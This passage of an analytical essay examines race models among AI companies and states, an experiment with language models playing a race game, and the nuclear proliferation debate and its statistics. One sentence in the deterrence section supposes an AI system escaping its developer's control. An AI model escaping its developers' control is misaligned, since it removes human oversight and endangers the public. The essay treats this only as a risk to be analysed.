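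Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies a similar race among AI companies. They are moving from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to spend on making its models more capable, and a disaster at one ruins all of them. Going slower leaves more time for safety research but also means more months of exposure to dangerous systems.

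Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, where a hazard of H means a 1 − e^−H chance of disaster (here e is the usual mathematical constant, about 2.718). With N companies, each one speeds up until a further month of delay by all of them would reduce the cumulative hazard by

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the companies stand to gain. This threshold is 5.0 per cent a month for two companies, 8.3 for three and 10.6 for four. A shared rule that maximised the companies' combined payoff would set the threshold at only 0.25 per cent, so they would accept far more delay. The table gives the results.

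| Companies | Length of the transition | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Extra companies raise the threshold because each company takes into account a smaller fraction of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it can win the prize.

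Gan assumes here that the total danger at a given pace is the same however many companies there are, so each company is less dangerous in a larger industry. This isolates the effect of competition on behaviour. If each company instead adds a fixed amount of danger, a fourth or fifth company can make the others slow down, because the prize becomes a smaller part of what they stand to gain. The total risk still rises with every company from the first to the fifth, because more companies could cause a disaster.

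One company can't reduce the risk much by slowing down alone. If one of three racing companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of their compute, and the risk falls only from 75 to 57 per cent. Gan finds that immediately publishing every discovery about capabilities would work much better, because no company could get ahead and all of them would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. But this result leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the discoveries too.

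### Would a worse disaster make the players stop?

Two players are enough to start a race in all of these models, so it matters whether two players can ever stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared disaster, however terrible, won't make them stop.

Suppose that AGI is worth 25 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player. Deploying it costs 10, and there is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which each player loses 100. Going first is then worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −10. Letting the rival go first is worth −20, because the disaster is just as likely and there is no prize. Each player would therefore rather deploy at an expected loss than wait. If each player loses 1,000 in the disaster instead, the figures are −190 and −200. Going first is still better by 10, because the expected loss from the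 disaster is the same whoever deploys.

Tan calls the conditions in which players deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example, players deploy if AGI is worth more than 12.5, but they don't expect to gain from it unless it is worth at least 37.5. If the disaster causes a loss of 1,000, the second threshold rises to 262.5 while the first stays the same, so a worse disaster makes the suicide region larger without making anyone more cautious. Tan says nuclear weapons are different because a state that doesn't strike first may avoid the war altogether, so it has more reason to hold back when the war would be worse.

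Fear of disaster can even speed up the race if players think their own AI is safer than their rivals'. Suppose a player still believes its own AI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster, but puts the rival's at 30 per cent. The advantage of going first rises from 10 to 20 if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and to 110 if it would mean a loss of 1,000.

All of this assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if you don't. In the equal-safety case, suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability q, and that nothing happens otherwise. Waiting is then worth −20q instead of −20, which is better than deploying if q is below 50 per cent. If the disaster means a loss of 1,000, waiting is better unless the rival is at least 95 per cent likely to deploy. So a worse disaster does deter people who have some doubt about what their rival will do. This is why the evidence on whether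 China is really racing matters so much.

Tan defends the assumption by pointing out that the model describes a race already under way. A RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, starts earlier, when both sides can still choose whether to race. If the harm from a misaligned AGI is greater than the advantage of being first, the RAND model has a stable outcome in which both sides hold back.

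*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a moratorium on superintelligence. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A pausing state poses no danger and can still win, though it is less likely to, so "pausing" here is closer to developing AI with the greatest possible care than to stopping. The size of the disaster no longer cancels out, because a state can reduce the danger by pausing even if its rival races.

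Suppose two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and both know fairly well what it takes to build superintelligence. By the formulas of Roussel and colleagues, both states race if the harm from a disaster would be less than about 1.6 times the benefit of winning safely. Both pause if it would be more than about 8.9 times that benefit, and between those thresholds they face a trust dilemma. If the states are twice as uncertain about the technology, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Certainty encourages racing because it makes cutting corners more likely to decide who wins.

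Roussel and colleagues expect more players to make a stable pause harder to achieve, but they base this on the older model by Armstrong and colleagues and haven't tested it in their own model.

### When rivals can respond to each other

Players in most of these models choose only once. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if either company's capabilities get ahead of it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits becomes possible. Fudenberg and Koh compare "racing", in which both companies always go at full speed, with "pacing", in which companies that are level with each other and with safety research advance only as fast as the research does.

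Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Each company's profits grow at a rate α with its own capabilities and shrink at a rate β with its rival's. If the hazard is a constant rate λ whenever capabilities are ahead of safety, there are three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
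- If λ is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cut-offs for danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, the danger is too small to outweigh the extra profits from faster progress, even when both companies race. Above 1, a company that is slightly ahead would rather slow down for a while than keep racing, even if its rival never slows down. Between 0.5 and 1, both companies are better off pacing but may still get stuck in a race.

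Greater danger therefore encourages restraint here, contrary to what Tan finds, because a company can delay the danger by slowing down, and its rival may slow down in response. Faster safety research also encourages restraint. If g is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cut-offs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. But when safety research is already far behind, the leading company may prefer to keep racing because the research would take too long to catch up.

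Fudenberg and Koh reach a very different conclusion about information from Armstrong and colleagues. A company whose progress stays hidden until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival notices, so cheating is more tempting. When the danger is moderate, pacing may survive only if the rival notices after a short delay. The teams in the 2013 model couldn't have used better information in this way because they couldn't respond to their rivals' actions. Transparency is more likely to help if players still have time to react to what they learn.

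### People and language models in a race game

Researchers have also tested how people and AI models behave in a simplified race. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) had language models play a game that Domingos and Han had already tried with human volunteers. Each round, two players secretly choose "safe", which moves them forward by 1, or "unsafe", which moves them forward by 1.5 and pays more immediately. After the fifth round and each later round, the game has a 20 per cent chance of ending. The player in front when the game ends wins a prize of 100.

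The winner then risks losing everything. The probability is the share of rounds in which the winner chose "unsafe", multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent fixed before the game. The loser faces no such risk. Unlike in the race models above, one player's recklessness can't ruin the other.

A model based on evolutionary game theory predicted that players would choose "unsafe" about 99 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, 98 per cent when it was 60 per cent, and 2 per cent when it was 90 per cent. Domingos and Han found no clear difference in how their human players behaved at 60 and 90 per cent. The opponent's last move predicted a person's next move better than the risk level did, and people who were behind tended to take more risks. Real players may therefore be much less sensitive to the size of a risk than theory suggests.

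The language models varied widely in how often they chose "unsafe" over the first five rounds: 17 per cent of the time for GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano and 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People chose it 56 per cent of the time. A model with an average close to the human one did not necessarily play like a person. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play and found that people used all of them, while three patterns accounted for 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games.

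For larger groups, Pham and colleagues ran 180 games in which copies of the same model played each other. The table gives the share of "unsafe" choices.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the group grew. This result is weak evidence about the effect of extra competitors, because the payoffs also changed with group size. If everyone plays safe, each player earns about 0.33 a round in a group of three but loses 0.2 a round in a group of five. The instructions also got longer, and there were no matching two-player games for comparison.

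It is also unclear how well the language models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of another, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on their instructions. Telling a model to act like someone who loves risk instead of someone who avoids it raised its share of "unsafe" choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. These results are a reason to be wary of using language models as stand-ins for governments or company bosses in a simulated race.

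### From models to real races

To apply any of these models to the real world, we first have to decide whether the players are states or companies. The race for frontier AI involves two states and at least half a dozen companies. On Gan's inputs, the chance of disaster is roughly 53 per cent if we count states and 81 per cent if we count companies. Fudenberg and Koh write about companies but think their results might also apply to the United States and China. That is plausible, but a government can regulate its companies or go to war, and the model includes neither option.

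Most of the models also assume identical players, but the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Inequality can produce outcomes that are impossible between equals. When Roussel and colleagues make one state more capable than the other, the leader sometimes pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the weaker state races because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up.

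The models can't estimate the real risk, because the payoffs and often the risk itself are assumptions. Gan assumes that three racing companies have a 75 per cent chance of disaster, a figure taken from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. When Gan assumes 25 per cent instead, a common rule still reduces the risk, to 3.8 per cent, but the size of the reduction changes with the starting figure.

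Models are useful for testing whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and Polborn's example is enough to disprove the claim that more competitors always make a race more dangerous. It also gives some support to the idea that two holders of a technology could be worse than five, but only if the extra holders don't add separate chances of disaster. Whether they do depends on the technology, and we can't learn that from a race model.

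## Would more nuclear-armed states make nuclear war more or less likely?

Nuclear weapons provide the longest test of whether a few holders are safer than many. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Seven more of today's nuclear states built weapons after that, as did South Africa, which later gave them up. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and political scientists have argued for decades about whether that should make us less afraid of new nuclear states.

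### Waltz's case for gradual spread

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Kenneth Waltz (1981) makes the best-known argument for spread, claiming that gradual spread is better than no spread or rapid spread. He starts from the fact that no world government protects states from each other, so each must provide for its own security. War becomes more likely when leaders expect to lose little by fighting or misjudge who will win. In 1914, France and Germany both hoped for victory, although each thought their forces were about equal.

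Nuclear weapons make this kind of mistake harder to make. A leader can see that attacking a nuclear state could lead to the loss of several cities, even without predicting the course of the campaign. Whether the number is two or ten hardly matters, so Waltz thinks a small arsenal deters almost as well as a large one, provided it is hard to destroy completely. If a state hides ten warheads separately and an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each, at least one survives about 65 per cent of the time.

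Waltz expected most new nuclear states to be ones that felt threatened, and thought they would be careful because they had so much to lose. China had not been reckless with nuclear weapons, although people had once feared it would be. Waltz also doubted that very unstable governments would get the bomb, since a weapons programme takes years of steady administration. He still thought the weapons should spread slowly, so that states had time to learn to live with them.

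Waltz also argued in the same paper that a world with two great powers is more peaceful than one with several, because each knows who its main rival is and can judge that rival's strength without guessing what allies will do. He thought more states could get the bomb without ending this arrangement, since small arsenals don't add up to a superpower's. That was reasonable in 1981, but China's build-up makes it less certain now. Someone who accepts Waltz's whole argument could therefore welcome a tenth nuclear state and still worry about the rise of a third great power.

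### Sagan's reply

Scott Sagan replied in "More Will Be Worse", a chapter of *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a later book by both men with the same title as Waltz's paper. Sagan accepts that leaders may intend to act rationally, but points out that large organisations have to carry out their decisions. These organisations follow fixed routines, settle for the first acceptable plan, and contain units that pursue their own interests. Sagan lists three conditions for stable deterrence:

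1. A state that already has the bomb must not attack a rival that is still building one.
2. Each side must have weapons that could survive a surprise attack.
3. Nobody must set off or launch a weapon by accident or without permission.

Waltz expects states to meet these conditions because it is in their interest. Sagan thinks armed forces often won't, unless civilians control them firmly. Officers tend to favour offensive plans, which let them choose the time and place of a battle, and they leave the aftermath to politicians. An attack on a rival's unfinished arsenal can therefore look better to a general than to a president. Waltz answers that the attacker would have to strike repeatedly or occupy the rival to stop it from starting again. States have nevertheless attacked nuclear programmes several times, as Fuhrmann discusses in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, though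 none of these attacks led to nuclear war.

Sagan takes much of the evidence from the United States, reasoning that if a professional military under strong civilian control has these problems, armed forces elsewhere are likely to have worse ones. This argument is fair for preventive war but less convincing for accidents, because a state with 50 bombs in storage has fewer opportunities for an accident than the United States, which kept thousands of weapons ready for use. Sagan partly agrees, and suggests that the United States and Russia should copy the newer nuclear states that keep small arsenals, store the parts of each weapon separately and put civilians in charge of the warheads.

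That advice partly conflicts with the second condition. Weapons stored in pieces are unlikely to go off by mistake, but an enemy may be able to destroy them before they are assembled. A new nuclear state that fears a surprise attack therefore has a reason to keep its weapons assembled and ready, which makes accidents more likely.

A 2009 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk, *Kenneth Waltz*, calls the debate between Waltz and Sagan unfair because Sagan has to be right only once, while Waltz has to be right every time. But a single nuclear war wouldn't settle whether the spread of nuclear weapons had done more harm than good, because the weapons might have prevented other wars.

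Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons have a 2 per cent chance each year of a war that would kill a million people, an average of 20,000 deaths a year. If both get the bomb, the chance of war falls to 0.4 per cent, but one war in ten becomes nuclear and kills 50 million, while the rest still kill a million. The average rises to 23,600 deaths a year. With these invented figures, Waltz is right that war becomes much rarer, but the expected death toll rises and the annual chance of nuclear war goes from zero to 0.04 per cent.

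### Should the weaker rival get the bomb too?

*An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation* (Bueno de Mesquita and Riker, 1982), published soon after Waltz's paper, makes a formal argument for spreading the bomb to particular states. It assumes that a conflict may become nuclear if only one side has the bomb, but probably won't if both do, because each fears retaliation. In the model, as more states get the bomb, the chance that a conflict between two states becomes nuclear first rises and then falls, reaching zero when every state is armed. (This is Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, not the co-author of the AGI race model above.)

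The risk rises and then falls because the number of one-sided pairs does. The table shows a hypothetical region of five states that are all rivals, where each one-sided pair adds one unit of risk. The last two columns show the total risk if each pair of nuclear states adds none, and if each adds half a unit.

| States with the bomb | One-sided pairs | Nuclear pairs | Total risk, nuclear pairs safe | Total risk, nuclear pairs half as dangerous |
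|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Arming all five states is safer than leaving one with a monopoly only if a nuclear pair is less than 40 per cent as dangerous as a one-sided pair. The region would also have to pass through the stages in the middle rows first. Worldwide, the nine nuclear states and the other 184 members of the United Nations form 1,656 one-sided pairs. That number would rise as more states armed, and it wouldn't fall back to 1,656 until 184 states had nuclear weapons.

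This is why the proposal is to spread nuclear weapons only to states that already face a nuclear rival. It works best when the two rivals have no other enemies. If the newly armed state has other enemies without nuclear weapons, arming it removes one dangerous imbalance but creates another with each of those enemies.

The only wartime use of nuclear weapons, by the United States against Japan in 1945, fits the assumption that one-sided conflicts are the dangerous ones. But it is a single case, and it happened when no other country could retaliate on Japan's behalf. Also, the model concerns deliberate use, while Sagan's main worry about two nuclear states is that they might go to war without intending to.

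### Do nuclear states fight fewer wars?

Researchers have tried to test these claims by recording whether pairs of states fought in each year. *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus, 2009) found that the odds of war drop steeply when both states have nuclear weapons and rise when only one does. Pairs of nuclear-armed states also seemed to take more risks in smaller disputes. Political scientists call this the stability-instability paradox. If both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, a limited fight looks safer.

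The numbers behind the drop are very small. Beiser-McGrath (2020), in *Separation and Rare Events*, counts 805 pair-years in Rauchhaus's data in which both states had nuclear weapons, with no wars. The other 454,814 pair-years contain 62 wars. If nuclear weapons had no effect and the same rate applied, we would expect about 0.11 wars in 805 pair-years, with a 90 per cent chance of seeing none.

But ordinary pairs of states may be the wrong comparison. If nuclear-armed pairs would have fought 25 times as often as ordinary pairs had they not had nuclear weapons, we would expect 2.7 wars between them, and the chance of seeing none would be only about 6 per cent. The evidence for a nuclear peace therefore depends on how often these states would have fought without the weapons, which we can't learn from the count of wars.

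Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reanalysed the data with different methods and found that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars, and neither more nor less prone to smaller conflicts. They say earlier work implied that such pairs were 2.7 million times less likely to go to war, a figure that Bell and Miller (2013) blame on a computational error. They note that many nuclear states have other reasons not to fight, such as distance and the damage any war between great powers would do.

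When one group has no wars at all, statistical estimates can become absurdly large, a known problem that arises because nothing in the data limits how strong the effect could be. A common correction can err in the opposite direction. In the simplest case, it amounts to adding half an observation to each category, including half a war between nuclear states. Beiser-McGrath shows that this makes pairs of nuclear states look more warlike than other pairs, by a factor of six using the paper's rounded figures and about 4.5 without rounding.

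The count of zero wars between nuclear-armed states leaves out the 1999 fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil, which killed over 1,000 people, the usual threshold for a war. Including it would make the rate of war among nuclear pairs about nine times the rate among other pairs. "Not significantly less likely" is therefore a fair description of the evidence, but researchers haven't shown that nuclear weapons have no effect.

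### Rivals are the states that seek the bomb

States with dangerous enemies have more reason to build nuclear weapons, so pairs of nuclear-armed states aren't a random sample. They would probably have quarrelled more than other pairs even without the weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, point out that a study of all pairs of states gives Botswana and Costa Rica the same weight as India and Pakistan.

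Even among nuclear states, most pairs are not rivals. Bailo and Goldsmith list 44 nuclear pairs between 1954 and 2010 and find no conflict in 25 of them. (Today's nine nuclear states form only 36 pairs; the others presumably involve South Africa.) India and Pakistan averaged 3.54 on a conflict scale where no pair scored above 7. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) averaged 1.00, and Britain and France scored zero.

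To find a better comparison, Bailo and Goldsmith used a method called synthetic control. For India and Pakistan, they combined several other pairs of states into an artificial pair with a similar history of conflict, and used it to estimate what would have happened without nuclear weapons. They did the same for China and India and for North Korea and the United States. Only one of the three cases fitted the general prediction that nuclear rivals fight conventional conflicts more often.

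Other studies have reached different results by making different comparisons. Bell and Miller found that states with nuclear weapons had more low-level conflicts with states that lacked them, apparently because the newly armed states took an interest in more places. *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) reanalyses their data and finds that this result is fragile, but that nuclear states are less likely to be the targets of military disputes. This is good evidence that the bomb can protect its owner, which explains why a state might want one. It does not show that the bomb makes the world safer, because a state that feels protected may leave its neighbours less safe.

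Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, find that pairs of nuclear-armed states are significantly more likely to fight indirectly. Counting only direct fighting can therefore make a change in the form of conflict look like a reduction in it. Indirect wars are less likely to bring the armies of two nuclear-armed states into direct combat, but they can still draw in the states that sponsor them.

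### Kargil and May 2025

India tested five nuclear weapons in May 1998, and Pakistan said it had tested six by the end of the month. In *The Perils of Proliferation in South Asia*, Sagan asks whether the tests would bring stability or nuclear war. Within about a year, Pakistani troops had crossed the Line of Control that divides Kashmir and occupied high ground near Kargil. India drove them back with artillery, infantry and air strikes but kept its forces on its own side of the line.

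Scholars disagree about why India held back. Paul Kapur cites the Indian army chief, who said the government wanted international support. Sumit Ganguly replies that an angry public and an approaching election would have outweighed world opinion, so the main reason must have been Pakistan's bomb. Bailo and Goldsmith, who quote both, think the evidence can't settle the matter. If Ganguly is right, nuclear weapons may have kept the war small, but they may also have made Pakistan bold enough to start it.

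India showed less restraint in 2025. In April gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck targets in Pakistani-administered Kashmir and in Pakistan itself, including Punjab province. Both countries used aircraft, missiles and drones, and attacked each other's air bases, before a ceasefire on 10 May.

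Waltz's supporters can point out that the fighting stopped after four days. But the fighting also showed that two nuclear states can bomb each other's home territory, and India went beyond the limit it had observed in 1999. Each such crisis that ends safely might make leaders more cautious or more willing to go a little further next time.

There is also a trade-off between conventional and nuclear safety. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) presents a model in which conventional war becomes much less likely if one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons, because the danger makes both sides more careful about starting any war. Hidden, well-protected missiles remove that incentive, but they may make a border war look like an acceptable risk.

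### What 77 years without a nuclear war can tell us

The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 puts a rough upper limit on the yearly risk. If the chance of nuclear war were a constant p each year, the chance of avoiding one for 77 years would be (1 − p)^77, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3.8 per cent. At 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out a constant yearly risk above about 4 per cent, but it does not rule out any lower risk.

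| Yearly risk | Chance of no nuclear war in 77 years | Chance of at least one in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | 10% |
| 1% | 46% | 63% |
| 2% | 21% | 87% |
| 3.8% | 5% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is only about twice as likely if the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent as if it is 1 per cent. Over the next century, however, a constant yearly risk of 0.1 per cent would mean about a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war, compared with about 63 per cent if the yearly risk were 1 per cent.

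The record is even weaker evidence on how the number of nuclear-armed states affects risk. From 1949 until China's first test in 1964, at most four states had nuclear weapons. The absence of nuclear war in those 15 years is compatible with a yearly risk of up to 18 per cent, and its absence in the 20 years since North Korea became the ninth holder is compatible with up to 14 per cent. The yearly risk could have risen or fallen severalfold as the bomb spread without leading to a nuclear war in either period.

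### Why do most known near misses involve two countries?

We might learn more about the risk of nuclear war from near misses than from the absence of a nuclear exchange so far. Several of the most serious near misses happened on 27 October 1962. An American U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace that day, and American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and had lost contact with Moscow. By some accounts, the captain wanted to fire the torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on board, argued against it.

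On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very poor. That November, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet Union put some nuclear-capable aircraft on alert. Historians still dispute how close the exercise came to causing a war.

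Close calls make it harder to believe that the risk of nuclear war is very low, but any estimate of how close each one came is a guess. If ten incidents each had an independent 5 per cent chance of leading to nuclear war, the world had a 60 per cent chance of avoiding war in all of them. If each had a 0.5 per cent chance, the world's chance of avoiding war was 95 per cent.

Most of the best-known near misses are American or Soviet, partly because of better records. Our World in Data's *Nuclear weapons* has a timeline of close calls based largely on a book by Toby Ord, which relies mostly on a 1981 US Defense Department summary of accidents with American weapons. China, Pakistan and North Korea have published nothing similar. Newer nuclear states make mistakes too. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan. It carried no warhead and killed nobody, and Pakistan did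 not retaliate.

Alert levels are also part of the explanation. A false alarm is most dangerous when a state has missiles ready to fire and plans that allow it to launch before enemy warheads arrive. Nearly all the warheads on high alert are American or Russian. A state that stores its warheads away from its missiles has more time to discover that an alarm is false.

Rivalry also affects how people interpret an accident. In February 2009 a British and a French submarine, both carrying nuclear missiles, collided in the Atlantic, and neither government suspected an attack. If an American and a Soviet submarine had collided in October 1962, their crews might easily have suspected one.

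We can't separate these causes neatly, because the two countries with the longest-running great-power rivalry also have the most weapons on alert and some of the best-documented accidents. The cluster would probably shrink if every country opened its archives. But the submarine collision suggests it wouldn't disappear, because the same kind of accident can be much less dangerous between friendly states.

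### From nine states to twenty

Going from nine nuclear-armed states to twenty would increase the number of pairs more than fivefold, from 36 to 190, because n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair were equally dangerous, adding those eleven states would be alarming.

Most pairs are harmless, however. Suppose that seven of today's 36 pairs are serious rivals, and that each of the eleven new nuclear states adds one more rivalry. The total would rise to 18, about 2.6 times as many. The new states could easily add more than one each, because states with enemies have more reason to build a bomb. A nuclear-armed South Korea would immediately have North Korea as a nuclear rival, and perhaps China and Russia too.

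The risk of accidents inside a state depends more on the number of arsenals than on the number of pairs of nuclear-armed states, so that risk might roughly double. It would grow more slowly if the new nuclear states kept small arsenals in storage, and faster if they kept weapons ready to launch, as the superpowers do.

People have long expected many more states to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Kurt Marisa, who reviewed the forecasts as a student in the early 1980s, found that many earlier predictions had been wrong, but that some analysts then expected 20 to 30 new nuclear states by the end of the century. Waltz was more cautious and thought there would be ten, twelve or eighteen "someday". He counted seven in 1981, and there are nine today.

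The forecasters had assumed that countries able to build a bomb would want one. Waltz cites an estimate by Joseph Nye that more than 40 countries could build one, but many governments decided they were better off without it. Treaties and export controls probably explain some of this restraint, though Kincade argues that domestic decisions, such as those about economics and internal politics, mattered at least as much.

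The slow spread of nuclear weapons is good for the world but makes the debate harder to settle. Apart from South Africa, only Pakistan and North Korea have acquired them since Waltz wrote, too few to support confident claims about a world of twenty nuclear states. The states that chose not to build the bomb might also handle it quite differently from the nine that did.

### Would deterrence work for AI and pathogens?

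Waltz's argument depends on the victim being able to identify its attacker and retaliate. Radar and satellites can usually show where a missile came from. The source of a new disease is harder to trace. Scientists still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, and the FBI took years to settle on a suspect for the 2001 anthrax letters. An attacker using AI would also be harder to identify if it worked through hacked or rented computers in other countries.

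Deterrence could still work to some extent. If a state would gain 10 from an attack and lose 1,000 from retaliation, even a 1 per cent chance of retaliation cancels the gain. But a government that is only 30 per cent sure who released a pathogen is unlikely to destroy a suspect's cities. The attacker may know this and conclude that it faces almost no chance of retaliation.

An attacker is harder to identify when more states hold the weapon. Suppose investigators find evidence that is ten times as likely if state A carried out the attack as if any other holder did. If two holders were equally suspect beforehand, this evidence raises the chance that A is guilty to 91 per cent. If twenty were, it raises the chance to only 34 per cent. The spread of biological weapons can therefore weaken deterrence even if every new holder is as rational as Waltz expects. The number of holders matters much less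 for nuclear missiles, because radar can show where a missile came from regardless of how many states have the bomb.

Deterrence also works only against deliberate attacks. It can't stop a virus from leaking out of a laboratory or an AI system from escaping its developer's control, although the fear of punishment might persuade governments to supervise laboratories and developers more carefully. Sagan's side of the debate applies more easily to these technologies, because laboratories and AI companies are also organisations with their own routines, deadlines and interests. They also use their technology every day, whereas a nuclear weapon can deter for decades without leaving its silo.

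## What happens when a catastrophic capability spreads to many hands?

The strongest argument for fearing spread doesn't depend on new holders being malicious or unusually careless. There only have to be enough of them. If each holder has a chance p of causing a disaster in a given period, it has a chance 1 − p of getting through the period safely. If there are n holders and they act independently, the chance that all of them get through safely is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one disaster is

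1 − (1 − p)^n.

Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, imagines a future Earth with 10 billion people, 500 of whom have a button that would destroy civilisation. Each of the 500 has a 1 per cent chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that at least one of them does so within a decade is 99 per cent, although only 0.000005 per cent of the population has a button. With the same individual risk, nine holders would give a chance of about 9 per cent, and 69 would bring it just above 50 per cent.

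The table shows how the total depends on both numbers.

| Chance per holder | 2 holders | 9 holders | 500 holders | 10,000 holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.09% | 4.9% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 39% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 8.6% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 19% | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The same formula can support the opposite conclusion, because the total risk depends on how risky each holder is as well as how many there are. If two hostile rivals each carry a 10 per cent risk, the total is 19 per cent. Five hundred holders would produce the same total if each carried a risk of 0.042 per cent, about 1/240 of a rival's. They are safer than the two rivals if each holder's risk is below that level, and more dangerous if it is above.

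Torres makes a similar point with two imaginary worlds. In the first, nearly everybody can get weapons that could destroy the world, but everyone is peaceful. In the second, there is only one such weapon and a quarter of the population can get it, but the people are psychopaths. Most of us would rather live in the first world, even though it has more weapons and more people with access to them. Torres adds that peaceful people still make mistakes, and sees no apparent link between good character and avoiding accidents. The argument from accidents is therefore harder to answer than the argument from malice, because a government might keep fanatics out of a laboratory but can't keep out everyone who might cause an accident.

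The 99 per cent figure also assumes that any press of the button ends civilisation. Real accidents vary in size, and most are far too small to do that. If only one accident in 1,000 led to a global disaster, Torres's 500 people would have a 0.5 per cent chance of causing one in a decade. The example therefore shows how dangerous widespread access to a doomsday device would be, but not how close anyone is to building one.

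### When the risks are not independent

Multiplying the chances together is correct only if the holders' failures are independent. Suppose that all 500 holders use the same safety equipment. There is an even chance that the equipment is sound and nobody has an accident, and an even chance that it has a hidden defect that gives each holder a 2 per cent chance of one. Each holder's risk is still 1 per cent on average, but the chance of at least one disaster is now about 50 per cent instead of 99 per cent, because accidents happen only if the equipment is defective.

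A shared cause therefore makes it more likely both that nothing goes wrong and that several things go wrong at once. If a single disaster would kill everyone, only the higher chance of avoiding disaster altogether matters. But if each disaster is survivable, the higher chance of several at once could outweigh that benefit, since a country might cope with one epidemic but not with five.

The same defence can also work against many holders. Suppose a defence stops nine disasters out of ten. If it succeeds or fails independently each time, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one disaster from the 500 holders gets through. If instead it has a 90 per cent chance of stopping every disaster and a 10 per cent chance of stopping none, that figure is about 10 per cent. A general defence, such as a vaccine that works against a whole family of viruses, could therefore be very valuable in a world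 with many holders, but everyone would be exposed if it failed.

Independence is an especially poor assumption for rivals. A war between two states is one event, so if the 10 per cent in the earlier example is the chance that they fight each other, the total risk is 10 per cent, not 19. Five hundred independent holders would then produce the same total risk at about 0.021 per cent each. A new holder can also change the risk from existing holders, by frightening them into an arms race or by making them more cautious. The formula folds all of these effects into p, which is what people who disagree about spread are arguing about.

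### The unilateralist's curse

Careful, well-meaning holders of a dangerous capability can still do harm if each decides alone whether to use it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine twenty technologically advanced countries, any of which could cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen conclude that this would do more harm than good, but the twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, cooling the climate for everyone.

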